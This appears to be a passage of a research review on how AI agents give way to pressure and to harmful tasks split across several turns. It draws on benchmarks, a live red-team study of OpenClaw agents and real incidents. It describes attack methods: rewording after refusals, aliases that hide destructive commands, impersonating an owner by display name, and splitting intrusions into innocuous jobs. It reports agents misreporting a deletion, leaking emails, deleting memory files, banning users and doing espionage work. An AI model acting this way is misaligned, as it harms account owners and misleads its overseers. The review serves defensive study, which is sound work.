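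Before any pressure, the 12 models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average. By the end of the messages, they had used it in 46.9%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pressure, because an agent that kept refusing through all 12 messages had 13 rounds to break the rule instead of one. The third column below shows the expected result if the agent had the same chance of breaking the rule in every round, independent of the other rounds.

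| Model | Used the forbidden tool before any pressure | Expected after 13 independent rounds | Actual total after all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 25% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 38% | 12.2% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 65% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 47% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 39% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | over 99% | 79.0% |

The repeated-request calculation, which assumes that rounds are independent, greatly overestimated how often 10 of the 12 models would break the rule, probably because some scenarios led a model to break it quickly and others rarely did. GPT-4o's total almost exactly matched the calculation. Gemini 2.0 Flash's total was twice what the calculation gives, which is good evidence that the messages or the repeated errors made it more likely to break the rule. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash looked equally safe before the pressure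 began, so a test that stopped there would have missed the later difference of more than 65 points.

GPT-4o's results also show that one refusal is weak evidence that an agent will keep refusing. The model gave up on the task at 52% of pressure levels, the highest rate of any model, but still used the forbidden tool in nearly half of the scenarios. Ending each run the first time GPT-4o gave up would have prevented any later forbidden calls.

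When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, more than 99% of the answers were no, so the models weren't confused about the rule. But whether they avoided the tool depended heavily on its name. When the researchers gave it a harmless-sounding name and kept the warnings, the average rate of use rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, and o4-mini's rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

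### One more message after a refusal

*Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026) isolates the effect of a single follow-up. The user asked for a routine check of a computer, and the agent had a tool that was described as doing this but would secretly send private files to an attacker. The tool's description included a warning to read the code first and not to use the tool if the code was unavailable. The model was DeepSeek V4 Pro, run in the Claude Code, OpenClaw and Hermes harnesses.

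The agent never used the malicious tool in 60 runs where the user sent only the first request. In two more sets of 60 runs, the user sent a second message if the agent refused. In one set, this was a fixed message that accepted the risk and asked the agent to continue, and two runs ended in theft (3.3%). In the other, the message answered the agent's particular reason for refusing, for example by claiming that the user had already reviewed the tool, and five runs ended in theft (8.3%).

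Han concludes that the pressure made little difference. The numbers are too small to show even that adapting the message helped. If the follow-up had no effect, a gap as large as the one between zero thefts without it and five with the adapted message would appear by chance about 6% of the time. But an 8.3% failure rate after one polite message would be serious for an agent that handles private files, since nobody can undo the theft. The most effective message also differed between harnesses. Both thefts with the fixed message happened in Claude Code, where the adapted message never worked. With 20 runs for each harness and message, this difference could easily be chance.

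*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested a wider range of pressure on 12 models. Each acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to recommend a supplier of printer toner. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, and the two suppliers with the right certificate charged nearly twice as much as the cheapest one without it. The assistant didn't place the order, so the results concern decisions that a person could still stop.

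In the basic tests, which varied the wording of the rule and the size of the fine, the models recommended a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. The researchers then added nine kinds of pressure from the employee, including a tight budget, a manager's approval and a plain order to ignore the rule. Urgency lowered the rate the most. When the employee claimed urgency and the prompt mentioned the rule without telling the assistant to follow it, and described the fine as small and unlikely, no model recommended a certified supplier more than 9% of the time. An instruction to obey the law regardless of the user's request raised Qwen 3.5 Flash to 100%, but left six of the other models below 15%.

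That result is less alarming than it looks. The urgent message explained that the certified suppliers' delivery times were too long, so no lawful choice could satisfy the employee. The best reply might have been that no certified supplier could deliver in time, but Okamoto and colleagues excluded replies that didn't name a supplier from their figures. The figures therefore don't measure how often a model would have raised the problem instead of picking a supplier.

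### How earlier answers affect later ones

Okamoto and colleagues also continued some of the conversations for a second turn. A neutral request to double-check was usually harmless. Assistants that had chosen a certified supplier kept that choice 80% to 100% of the time, and many that hadn't corrected themselves. GLM 4.7 Flash was an exception, and tended to abandon lawful choices and keep unlawful ones.

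The first turn strongly affected agents' later choices. In one comparison, when DeepSeek V3.2 had chosen a certified supplier without any pressure, it kept to that choice only 25% of the time after the employee reported a manager's order to buy the cheapest. If it had already resisted a similar claim in the first turn, it kept to its choice 95% of the time. Yielding to pressure also made later correction less likely. Kimi K2.5 corrected itself after a neutral request to double-check 62% of the time when it had broken the rule without pressure, but only 20% of the time when it had broken the rule because of an appeal to the budget.

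Okamoto and colleagues think a model becomes more committed to a position after having to defend it, but selection could explain part of the difference. Suppose DeepSeek's first answer is firm in some runs and tentative in others. Pressure in the first turn removes most of the tentative runs, and the remaining ones would have done better in the second turn anyway. The budget appeal was also still in the conversation when Kimi double-checked its answer, so Kimi still had a reason to choose the cheaper supplier. Researchers could separate these effects by writing the same first answer into every conversation and varying only whether pressure came before it.

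Either way, $p_i$ in the earlier formula depends on the conversation so far. If one claim of authority fails, the next may be less effective, and once a caller has won a small concession, keeping it may be easier.

A model's resistance to one kind of pressure also doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another. Kimi K2.5 was the only model that never gave the last shock in the Milgram-style experiment. But as a purchasing assistant, it never chose a certified supplier for urgent orders unless it was also told to obey the law. Buying toner from an uncertified supplier resembles ordinary office work and is less obviously harmful than giving someone electric shocks.

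### Why models give way

Models may give in because they defer to the people they work for. Developers train them to be helpful, and a user who insists makes clear what they want. But if deference were the main cause, direct instructions should work best. Under the same rule and fine, gpt-oss-120b chose a certified supplier 67% of the time when the employee openly overrode the rule, and 9% of the time when the order was urgent. Qwen 3.5 Flash did so 12% of the time after the override and never under urgency, so deference may matter more for some models. PropensityBench can't show whether deference is the main cause, because its later messages came from more senior people and also described worse consequences.

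A record of the user's approval may sway an agent more than the user's insistence. In a separate part of Han's experiment, the agent's memory contained a false note that the user had approved the malicious tool and wanted no further checks. DeepSeek V4 Pro used the tool in 90% of these runs, even though it carried the same warning. When a user pressed the agent directly, it gave way only 8.3% of the time, but the note was also more explicit about skipping the checks.

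Commitment to earlier choices is another possible explanation. It fits the results for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 as purchasing assistants, apart from the problem of selection. One form of commitment in people is the sunk-cost effect, where someone continues a failing project because of what they have already invested. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120b for this effect and found none. That is some evidence against explaining the model's behaviour by analogy with human commitment, though a model could still stick to earlier decisions for other reasons.

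Pihlakas and Dagohoy suggest a simpler mechanism. A language model continues the text in front of it, so a history full of button presses makes another press more likely, whatever the presses mean. Removing the comments left a more uniform list, which would explain why obedience increased. But the comments also contained the model's objections, and losing those could have increased obedience even if the model had no tendency to repeat patterns. The researchers propose hiding the model's past actions from it altogether as a better test.

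Han's results suggest that repetition alone isn't enough to make every model use a malicious tool. In one harness, when a note recorded only that earlier checks with a similar tool had gone well, DeepSeek V4 Pro still never used the malicious tool in 20 runs. When the note added that the user had approved the tool, DeepSeek used it in 20% of runs. For MiniMax-M3, the note without the approval was enough to raise the rate of malicious tool use from 15% to 45%.

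The PropensityBench results are also hard to explain by commitment or repetition. An agent that had kept trying the safe tool had been following the rule, so the forbidden call broke with its earlier behavior. For GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B, more than 90% of forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message.

These results better fit the idea that the goal of finishing the task outweighs caution. Sehwag and colleagues found that the reason models gave most often for using the forbidden tool was that the task required it. Such reasons are weak evidence by themselves, because a model can give a plausible justification that had no influence on its decision. The design of the experiments is more informative. Breaking the rule was the only way to finish the task in PropensityBench and the only way to meet the deadline in the purchasing test, and both produced high rates of rule-breaking. In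 Han's test of follow-up messages, the agent could often do the check through the command line instead, and pressure had only a small effect.

But a blocked task doesn't always lead to a violation. Han also tested a task that the agent could complete only with a malicious tool. With the warning in place, DeepSeek V4 Pro never called the tool in 60 runs and left the task unfinished. Nobody pressed it to continue, so the experiment doesn't show whether an insistent user could have persuaded it to call the tool.

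Some of the obedience in the Milgram-style experiment could also be role-play, since the original is famous and the models' training data probably included its results. Bose tested a similar possibility with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which actors all give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120b never went along with the group when the prompt left the experiment unnamed. Naming it raised the rate to 83%, and the model sometimes stated the right answer before giving the wrong one. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either case. Role-play is a less likely explanation for the purchasing assistants' behavior, because their prompts described an ordinary office and no experiment.

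## Harm spread over several messages

In *harm spread over turns*, a user divides a harmful task into messages that each look harmless, to avoid a refusal instead of insisting after one. A *turn* is one user message and everything the agent does in response, which may include many tool calls.

### Why judging each message misses the harm

Suppose a thief gets into a customer's bank account. The thief asks the bank's agent to add a payee called "Landlord", later asks for a higher daily limit because of a house move, and then asks it to pay the landlord. Honest customers make each of these requests too. The theft becomes visible only when someone considers the requests together and checks the account number behind the name.

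Suppose also that the bank has a filter that gives each message $m_i$ a harm score $h(m_i)$ and blocks any message that scores above $\tau$. The thief gets through if

$$\max_i h(m_i) \le \tau \quad\text{although}\quad h(m_1, \dots, m_n) > \tau,$$

where the second score is the one the filter would give to the whole conversation. Lowering $\tau$ would catch more thieves, but it would also stop honest customers from adding a payee.

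The model itself reads the whole conversation, so it could in principle notice the pattern. But it learned to refuse requests that resemble harmful examples from its training, and no single piece has to resemble one. Tools may make the attack easier. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the threshold for refusal is higher with tools, and if this also applies to each piece, a fairly suspicious piece can still get through.

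Dividing a harmful task over several messages also makes chatbots more likely to help with it. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) gave chat models 132 harmful goals, either in a single request or over a conversation in which another model played the user. The harm score was higher in conversations, rising from 10% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 1% to 42% for Qwen3-4B and from 0% to 14% for GPT-5-mini. The researchers had selected or rewritten the goals to fall naturally into at least three stages, so the rise would probably be smaller for harmful requests in general.

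*HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to test agents over whole conversations. GPT-4o played both the users and the tools in 132 scenarios, and the agents showed some safety risk in 62% of the simulations. To compare one turn with several directly, the researchers removed the tools and used 39 scenarios based on three published collections of jailbreaks. GPT-4-turbo was less safe over several turns with two of the collections, but not with the third, which came out after the model did. Zhou and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4-turbo on the two older collections, which would have made tests with single requests overstate its safety. Extra turns could also help, because simulated users with honest aims sometimes gave the agent information it needed to avoid a mistake.

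### How tools hide parts of a task

An agent can store part of a task outside the conversation by saving text in a file, changing a system setting or defining an *alias*, a short name for a longer command. A later message can then use what the agent stored without repeating it. If the agent has made "backup" an alias for a command that deletes files, a filter that checks only the latest message will find only a request to run a backup. The harmful part may never appear in the user's messages, for example if the user tells the agent to download a file and post whatever it contains.

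In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark of divided tasks of this kind. They took 365 harmful tasks, mostly from existing benchmarks, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite each one as a series of messages with the same aim. The tasks involve five tools: a file system, a web browser, a database, a command line and the note-taking app Notion. The rewritten tasks have two to seven turns and average 3.19.

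About 70% of the rewrites use *addition*, which leaves the harmful content whole but puts a layer in front of it, such as an alias or a file that the agent opens later. The other 30% use *decomposition*, which breaks the content into pieces that the agent either assembles at the end or carries out one at a time until the damage is complete. Both methods can work through data files or system state, such as the command history.

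Averaged over six models, the attack success rate was between 68% and 74% for every combination of method and hiding place. Using system state instead of data files raised the success of decomposition from 67.9% to 73.7% but lowered the success of addition from 72.2% to 69.9%. These figures only partly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that agents are most vulnerable to attacks through system state. Claude chose the method to suit each task, so the categories contain different tasks, and this could explain a gap of a few points.

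### The same task in one message and in several

All six models completed more harmful tasks when the request came in several messages. The increase averaged about 16 percentage points and ranged from 8.8 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 27.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose completion rate rose from about 45% to 72%.

DeepSeek's small rise doesn't mean that it resisted well. It already completed about 80% of the tasks when it received them in one message, so its rate couldn't rise much further. A fairer comparison divides the rise by the share of tasks that the agent had not completed in the single-message version:

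$$g = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{several}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{one}}}{1 - \text{ASR}_{\text{one}}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. This gives about 49% for Claude and 44% for DeepSeek, so dividing the tasks removed a similar share of whatever protection each had. GPT-5.2 did better, at about 22%. Its attack success rate rose by 14.2 points to 51%.

Falling refusal rates suggest that the rise in attack success is a safety problem, and not simply a result of smaller steps being easier to carry out. Claude's refusal rate fell by 28.1 points, almost exactly as much as its attack success rose, and DeepSeek's fell by 6.0 points.

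The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In some further tests on 100 tasks that the researchers describe as randomly sampled, Claude's attack success rate rose from 44% with one message to 88% with several. The rate with several messages was only 72% on the full benchmark. A random sample of 100 would almost never differ from the full set by 16 points, so either the sample wasn't random or something else about the runs had changed.

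A determined person may get an agent to complete more harmful tasks than the automatic rewrites do. Four security experts, who had not seen the benchmark's examples, each split 25 harmful tasks across several messages by hand. Claude completed 39% of these tasks in their original form and 93% after they were split.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of more turns on Claude, using 70 tasks. They either had a model divide the tasks more finely, into five to ten turns, or kept the original division and inserted simple, unrelated tasks between the messages. Attack success rose with the number of turns in both versions, and finer division was consistently more effective. Unrelated tasks don't make the harmful pieces look more innocent, so the distance between the pieces also seems to matter. That fits the finding by Takehi and colleagues that repeating the original request just before the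 final answer made models somewhat safer.

### How many plans an attacker needs

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun et al., 2026) measures how hard an attacker has to work, which a single success rate doesn't show. It uses STING, an automated attacker that takes its tasks from AgentHarm. One model invents an innocent-looking character and writes a plan that divides the task into phases. A second model plays the character and sends the messages. Two more models judge whether the agent has refused and whether it has completed the current phase. After a refusal, the attacker rewrites its message and tries again, so STING combines dividing the task with some persistence. Each plan gets up to ten turns, and the attacker can try up to ten plans.

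Let $S$ be the number of the first plan that succeeds, with $S = \infty$ if none does. Because $S$ varies from task to task, Talokar and colleagues treat it as a random variable and borrow methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. The *discovery function* is the share of tasks on which the agent has given way by plan $s$:

$$D(s) = \Pr(S \le s).$$

Adding up its values over a budget of $K$ plans gives one number, which they call *restricted mean jailbreak discovery*:

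$$\text{RMJD}(K) = \sum_{s=1}^{K} D(s).$$

Suppose two agents each give way on 60% of tasks within ten plans. When the first agent gives way, it does so on the first plan, so $D(s)$ is 0.6 throughout and the sum is 6. The second gives way only on the tenth plan, so its sum is 0.6. The attack success rate is the same for both, but an attacker needs ten times as many plans to succeed against the second.

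The method also gives the chance that a plan succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed,

$$h(s) = \Pr(S = s \mid S \ge s),$$

known as the *hazard*. It is like $p_i$ in the formula for repeated requests, but it counts plans instead of requests. Researchers can compare hazards between conditions while allowing for the fact that some tasks are harder than others. Talokar and colleagues did this for seven languages. With Qwen3-Next, the hazard was 26% to 56% lower in Telugu than in English, while with Gemini 3 Flash it was 18% to 108% higher in Urdu. They found no consistent tendency for attacks to work better in languages with less training data, although earlier studies of chatbots had. Qwen's lower hazard in Telugu is also weak evidence of caution, because the agent often called the right tools but got results that didn't serve the attacker's purpose.

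The table shows average AgentHarm scores, which include partial credit. The last column gives scores for harmless versions of the tasks, where Talokar and colleagues report them.

| Model | One request | STING, up to five plans | STING, up to ten plans | Harmless tasks, one request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35% | 68% | 73% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31% | 57% | 62% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46% | 48% | 51% | 76% |
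| GPT-5.1 | 24% | 30% | 34% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 28% | 32% | – |

STING roughly doubled the score for three of the models. Qwen3-Next did almost as well on harmful tasks as on harmless ones, so its refusals offered little protection against this attacker. The rise for Gemini 3 Flash was small enough that it could be due to chance.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of dividing the task. STING's score for each task is the best result from all the plans it tried, while the single request got only one try. Repeating the single request ten times and keeping the best result would be a fairer baseline.

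The discovery function also doesn't strictly measure harmful action. A plan succeeds when the judge model rates every phase as complete, and some agents completed a phase by writing an answer from their own knowledge without calling a tool. Despite its extra detail, RMJD ranked these five models in much the same order as the average scores did.

STING also provides evidence that filters that check each message separately miss harmful tasks divided across several messages. Talokar and colleagues ran Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small model that looks for jailbreaks and prompt injections, on every message to Qwen3-Next. In English, this lowered the harm score by only 3.8%. A safety instruction in the system prompt lowered it by 38.9%, but also lowered the score on harmless tasks by 5.7%. The agent could therefore recognise many of the divided tasks as harmful from the conversation, but often didn't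 act on this without the instruction.

### More steps without a divided task

Spreading an attack over several turns doesn't by itself make it more effective. Talokar and colleagues also tried X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack designed for chatbots, on agents with the same tools. All five models scored lower than with a single request. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 2% instead of 16%.

A comparison in an appendix by Rodríguez and colleagues suggests the same. They measured how often eight open-weight models refused AgentHarm tasks in their first response, and how often the models ended in a refusal when they could work over many steps. The two rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average, with four models refusing more often over many steps and four less often. Llama 3.1 8B had by far the largest difference, with its refusal rate rising from 7.5% to 31.6%. Without it, the average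 difference is under four points.

This doesn't contradict MT-AgentRisk, because the two experiments changed different things. Rodríguez and colleagues gave the agent the whole harmful task at the start, so the request was in the first context $C_1$ and every later one, and running the loop for longer didn't hide it. In a divided task, $C_1$ contains only the first harmless-looking piece, and the agent may have done most of the work before the purpose becomes clear. A bank's agent can refuse an openly fraudulent request immediately, even if the transfer would take 20 tool calls, but it has no reason to refuse the thief's first message, which only asks it to add a payee.

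The appendix offers useful evidence that testing the first response can reasonably predict how an agent behaves on an openly harmful task. In 88.5% of cases, the two measurements agreed on whether the model refused. But Rodríguez and colleagues also changed the prompt format and the available tools, and they don't present the comparison as controlled. They counted a run as a refusal if it ended in one, so an agent could make a harmful tool call, refuse to continue and still appear safe.

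### What earlier steps leave in the context

Once an agent has completed part of a harmful task, its earlier actions become part of the context for its next decision. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) tested whether a record of bad behaviour leads to more of it. Each of 100 scenarios described three harmful actions that the model had supposedly taken, such as buying a leaked exam paper and studying from it. The model then chose its next action from two safe options and two unsafe ones.

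With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action. When the prompt also told them to stay consistent with the strategy in the history, and that history was unsafe, they chose an unsafe action in 91% to 98% of scenarios. When the earlier actions were safe, the instruction had almost no effect, and no model chose an unsafe action more than 8% of the time. As in a divided task, the instruction looks harmless by itself and is dangerous only when combined with earlier messages, so a filter that checked only the system prompt would have no reason to block it.

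With the consistency instruction, one harmful action in the history raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of unsafe choices from 4% to 100%. GPT-5.5's rate stayed at 3% or below after one harmful action and reached 76% after two.

Smaller models from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly resisted. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose an unsafe action in 14% of scenarios with the instruction, and GPT-5.4 nano in 7%. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that more capable models are better at continuing a pattern. They may also be better at obeying the system prompt, which told them to continue a harmful course. The neutral prompt is a better test of the history's influence, and its results were mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose unsafe actions 76% of the time, though this fell to 47% when the options appeared in other orders.

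In the experiment, the models stated one choice per scenario but did not carry it out, and step-by-step reasoning was turned off where possible. The histories were short summaries. A real agent's log would be longer and might make the harmful pattern harder to see.

Text from an attack can also stay in the context. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, tested eight open-weight agents on 192 office-style tasks. In the risky version of each task, the user also asked for something the rules forbade, such as marking an aircraft defect as deferred before an engineer had signed for it. They paused the agent before the forbidden action and resumed it with either a neutral reminder or a reminder to check for harm and missing permissions. They ran each case both with the jailbreak text still in the context and with harmless text in its place.

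The jailbreak text had no consistent effect, despite the paper's title. Wang and colleagues counted how often an agent took the forbidden action after both kinds of reminder. Their published counts add up to a rate of 2% without the jailbreak text and 13% with it for Mistral Small, and 6% and 17% for Gemma 3 12B. The rate was lower with the jailbreak text for five other agents and the same for Llama 3.1 8B. Both conditions included the request for the forbidden action, and some agents often took it without the jailbreak text. Qwen3-14B did so after both reminders in 90% of cases. The agents always resumed the task they had been working on, so these results may not apply to new tasks in the same conversation.

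The safety reminder didn't reliably stop agents from continuing either. Qwen3.5-9B took 258 forbidden actions in 760 cases after the safety reminder, down from 440 after the neutral one. Qwen3-14B's count rose slightly, from 671 to 701, and Mistral Small's fell slightly, from 144 to 134. In 13% of the harmless versions, Mistral Small also failed to finish legitimate work after the safety reminder that it had completed after the neutral one.

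## What live deployments show

In most of the experiments on pressure and divided tasks, a harmful tool call couldn't affect anyone outside the test. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up six agents with working email accounts, files and access to shared chat servers, and had twenty AI researchers try to break them over two weeks. The study describes 16 cases, including five it lists as failed attacks.

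### Six agents with few restrictions

The agents ran in OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. People reached them by email and through Discord, a chat service. At every turn, OpenClaw loaded files containing the agent's instructions and notes into its context, and the agents could edit these files.

This set-up went against OpenClaw's security advice. Its developers don't intend an agent to serve several users, and they advise owners not to let untrusted people message it directly on services like Discord. The researchers did both, and they also lifted the default limits on tools and gave the agents unrestricted use of the command line, sometimes with administrator rights. Following the advice would have prevented some of the failures by keeping strangers out.

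### A reset that left the email in place

Ash reset its own email account to delete a secret, but the email containing it survived. The researcher Natalie had given Ash a made-up password to keep secret, and wanted the email deleted after Ash revealed on Discord that a secret existed. The reset wiped the email set-up on Ash's machine but didn't affect the mailbox on the provider's server. Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, but Ash's owner, Chris, could still see the message in the mailbox, and he had to reinstall the email software by hand. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could have just asked Natalie to change the password.

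Besides the missing delete tool and the model's poor judgement, the system also had no check on who could authorise the reset. Ash asked for confirmation before acting, as OpenAI trained Operator to do, but it asked Natalie, who had no authority over the account, instead of the owner, so the confirmation step did not protect the owner.

The next day, Ash posted online that the episode confirmed that the agent would refuse harmful requests "even from authority figures". An agent's description of its own limits is poor evidence of what it will do.

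### Guilt, urgency and rewording

Ash had also published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained in a public channel. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name, but Alex kept demanding more. Ash deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, offered to show Alex a record of the deletions and eventually agreed to leave the server.

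Some of Ash's limits held. It wouldn't show Alex the full memory file. It offered to delete the file but withdrew the offer, and still refused when Alex made forgiveness conditional on deletion. Guilt led Ash to make larger and larger concessions, but not to give up its firmest refusal. Ash promised for more than an hour to leave. Chris then ended the episode by telling Ash it could stay, and it agreed at once.

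Shapira and colleagues suspect that the model's training to be helpful and to respond to distress made it easy to exploit. This is plausible, but they had no differently trained model to compare it with. The harness also contributed. Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to stop incoming messages and kept replying to them. Only an administrator could remove it from the server.

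Another researcher, Aditya, got Ash to disclose other people's emails by blaming it for lost messages, accusing it of disregarding privacy and then claiming to be running out of time. Ash first listed only Aditya's four emails. After more requests, it sent a file with the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to Aditya, and later the contents of nine unrelated emails. The model released them without establishing why a non-owner needed them, and the email tool gave access to the whole mailbox regardless of who was asking.

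In the clearest case of an agent abandoning its refusals, a researcher used rewording rather than guilt. The researcher, called Negev, persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and keep a link to it in its memory. Negev could still edit the document, and added "holidays" on which Ash had to behave in particular ways. Ash refused these instructions about half the time. After each refusal, Negev reworded the instruction, sometimes to address the reason Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case. It tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and it removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

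Both the model and the harness failed here. The model's refusals depended on the wording of Negev's instructions as well as their content, and the harness let an outsider change text that Ash treated as rules.

### Who is asking

One researcher tried to pass as Ash's owner, Chris, by changing a Discord display name to "Chris". In a channel where the two had already talked, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID wasn't Chris's, and refused. The same approach worked in a new private channel, where Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation and relied on the display name and tone. Ash obeyed instructions to delete the files that stored its memory and character, change its name and give someone else administrative access. The main failure was a missing identity check, because the harness could have compared the user ID with Chris's in any channel.

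Natalie later used the same impersonation to report an invented emergency. Ash emailed a false accusation to its entire contact list and tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The post failed only because of an unrelated account suspension.

The agent Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number in an email, but then sent the whole email with that number and a bank account number still in it. The details were fictional. The model treated the request for the number as sensitive, but not the ordinary request for emails that contained the same information. A check on the requester's identity would have blocked both requests, because the person asking wasn't Jarvis's owner.

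Other failures had less to do with who was asking. After a researcher told Ash and Flux to respond to each other, they exchanged messages for about an hour, and Ash started background programs with no stopping condition. The model set these programs up badly, and the harness put no limit on them. In another test, about ten emails with large attachments knocked out the mail server that Doug and Mira used, an ordinary capacity problem that could have happened with any model.

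When Quinn wrote about politically sensitive topics, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, its replies broke off with an "unknown error". Shapira and colleagues attribute the errors to the model provider's service. An agent can therefore inherit restrictions from the service as well as from the model's training, and its owner may not be able to see why a task failed.

### Agents that held firm

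Ash refused to forge the sender of an email, even when Natalie presented this as a harmless technical exercise. In another attempt, an agent asked to pass a disguised malicious message on to other agents decoded it and refused. It also rejected instructions hidden in an image and more than 14 variations on fake system tags and role-play.

Jarvis had already disclosed private emails, but it refused to alter them. A researcher argued that Jarvis could edit the stored messages directly because it shared storage with the mail server. Jarvis kept refusing, and since the harness apparently didn't prevent the change, the model's refusal did. Forgery and tampering are easy to recognise as harmful, whereas most of the requests that succeeded looked more like office work, such as listing emails or updating a memory file.

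Doug and Mira also rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over his accounts. They were right to reject it, but they had checked the claim by asking the Discord account that the email described as stolen. If the warning had been true, the impostor could have given the same answer. The model reasoned badly, and the harness gave it no independent way to identify the owner.

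Natalie separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, although both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw. Doug later warned Mira that the request resembled an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. The researchers found no record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so it might not have lasted beyond that conversation.

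### Why these cases give no failure rate

A single case proves that a failure can happen, and the logs show how it happened. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of attempts, since ten breaches would be 50% of 20 attempts but 1% of 1,000. Shapira and colleagues didn't record every unsuccessful attempt, and participants kept changing their approach until something worked. Even a complete count would give the failure rate for determined researchers, not ordinary users.

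Failed attacks don't prove that an agent is safe. Several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded by opening a new channel.

Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, had many of the serious failures, but it was also the most frequent target. The Kimi and Claude agents had different owners and ran on different Discord servers, and researchers mostly tried different attacks on them. Ash's failures therefore don't show that Kimi K2.5 is less safe than Claude Opus 4.6.

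### A support agent that gave away accounts

In spring 2026, attackers also tricked Meta's public support agent into starting password resets without verifying their identity, according to TechRadar's *Meta patches flaw that allowed MetaAI support bot to hand out password*. They offered the stolen accounts for sale on Telegram. *Meta Support Chatbot Hands Over Instagram Accounts*, by the security company PointGuard AI, adds that the agent would link an attacker's email address to someone else's Instagram account, after which the attacker could take over the account with an ordinary password reset.

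Meta said that at most 20,225 accounts were affected. The attacks ran from mid-April until 31 May, when Meta detected them and disabled the tool. The decisive failure was the missing identity check. A more cautious model might have refused some requests, but it couldn't have reliably distinguished attackers from locked-out customers, because both would ask for the same thing.

Most of the incidents reported since September 2026 have not involved someone talking an agent into a harmful act. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes how banks detected customers' personal AI agents inside their accounts in October. Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, cites bank sources who believe that agents acted independently of their users' instructions, which would be a serious failure of a different kind.

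### An espionage campaign with Claude Code

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to break into organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful of them.

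The attackers claimed to work for legitimate security companies and told Claude that it was helping to test defences. Their software then split each attack into small technical jobs for separate Claude agents, and each job looked legitimate by itself. In the laboratory tests of divided tasks, the model could usually read the whole conversation. Here, the attackers' software kept track of the overall plan, and an agent that saw only one piece was much less likely to recognise it.

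Dividing the work doesn't fully explain why Claude complied, because it also sorted stolen data by intelligence value and wrote detailed records of the attacks. Those tasks are hard to mistake for routine technical work, so the story about security testing, which Claude accepted although nobody had verified it, probably mattered too. The attackers also controlled the harness, so they had no reason to build in limits that would stop them.

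Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a system to breaking into it. The estimate doesn't measure how often the attacks succeeded or how often Claude refused. Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers down. For example, it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so they had to check its results.

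The case shows that a model with extensive safety training can carry out real intrusions for someone who lies about the purpose. The company suggests that other leading models would probably behave similarly, but it could observe only the use of Claude, so we don't know whether another model would have resisted better.

### Attackers who choose their own model

Anthropic could ban the group's accounts because the group was using its service, but an attacker who downloads an open-weight model has no such account to ban. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quotes NCSC officials as saying that attackers combine automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell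 access to models that run on someone else's servers. Using a reseller doesn't remove a model's refusals, but it may make the attacker harder for the provider to identify and ban.

Someone who chooses both the model and the harness can pick a model that refuses less, or one whose refusals someone has already removed, like the edited models that Lermen and colleagues found online. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that attackers use older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If a model refuses, the user can try again in a new session. The earlier refusal is then no longer in the context, so the attempts may be closer to independent than repeated requests in one conversation.

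Loui also described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the agent to find a way in, without explaining how. The agent apparently needed no elaborate persuasion, and it found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

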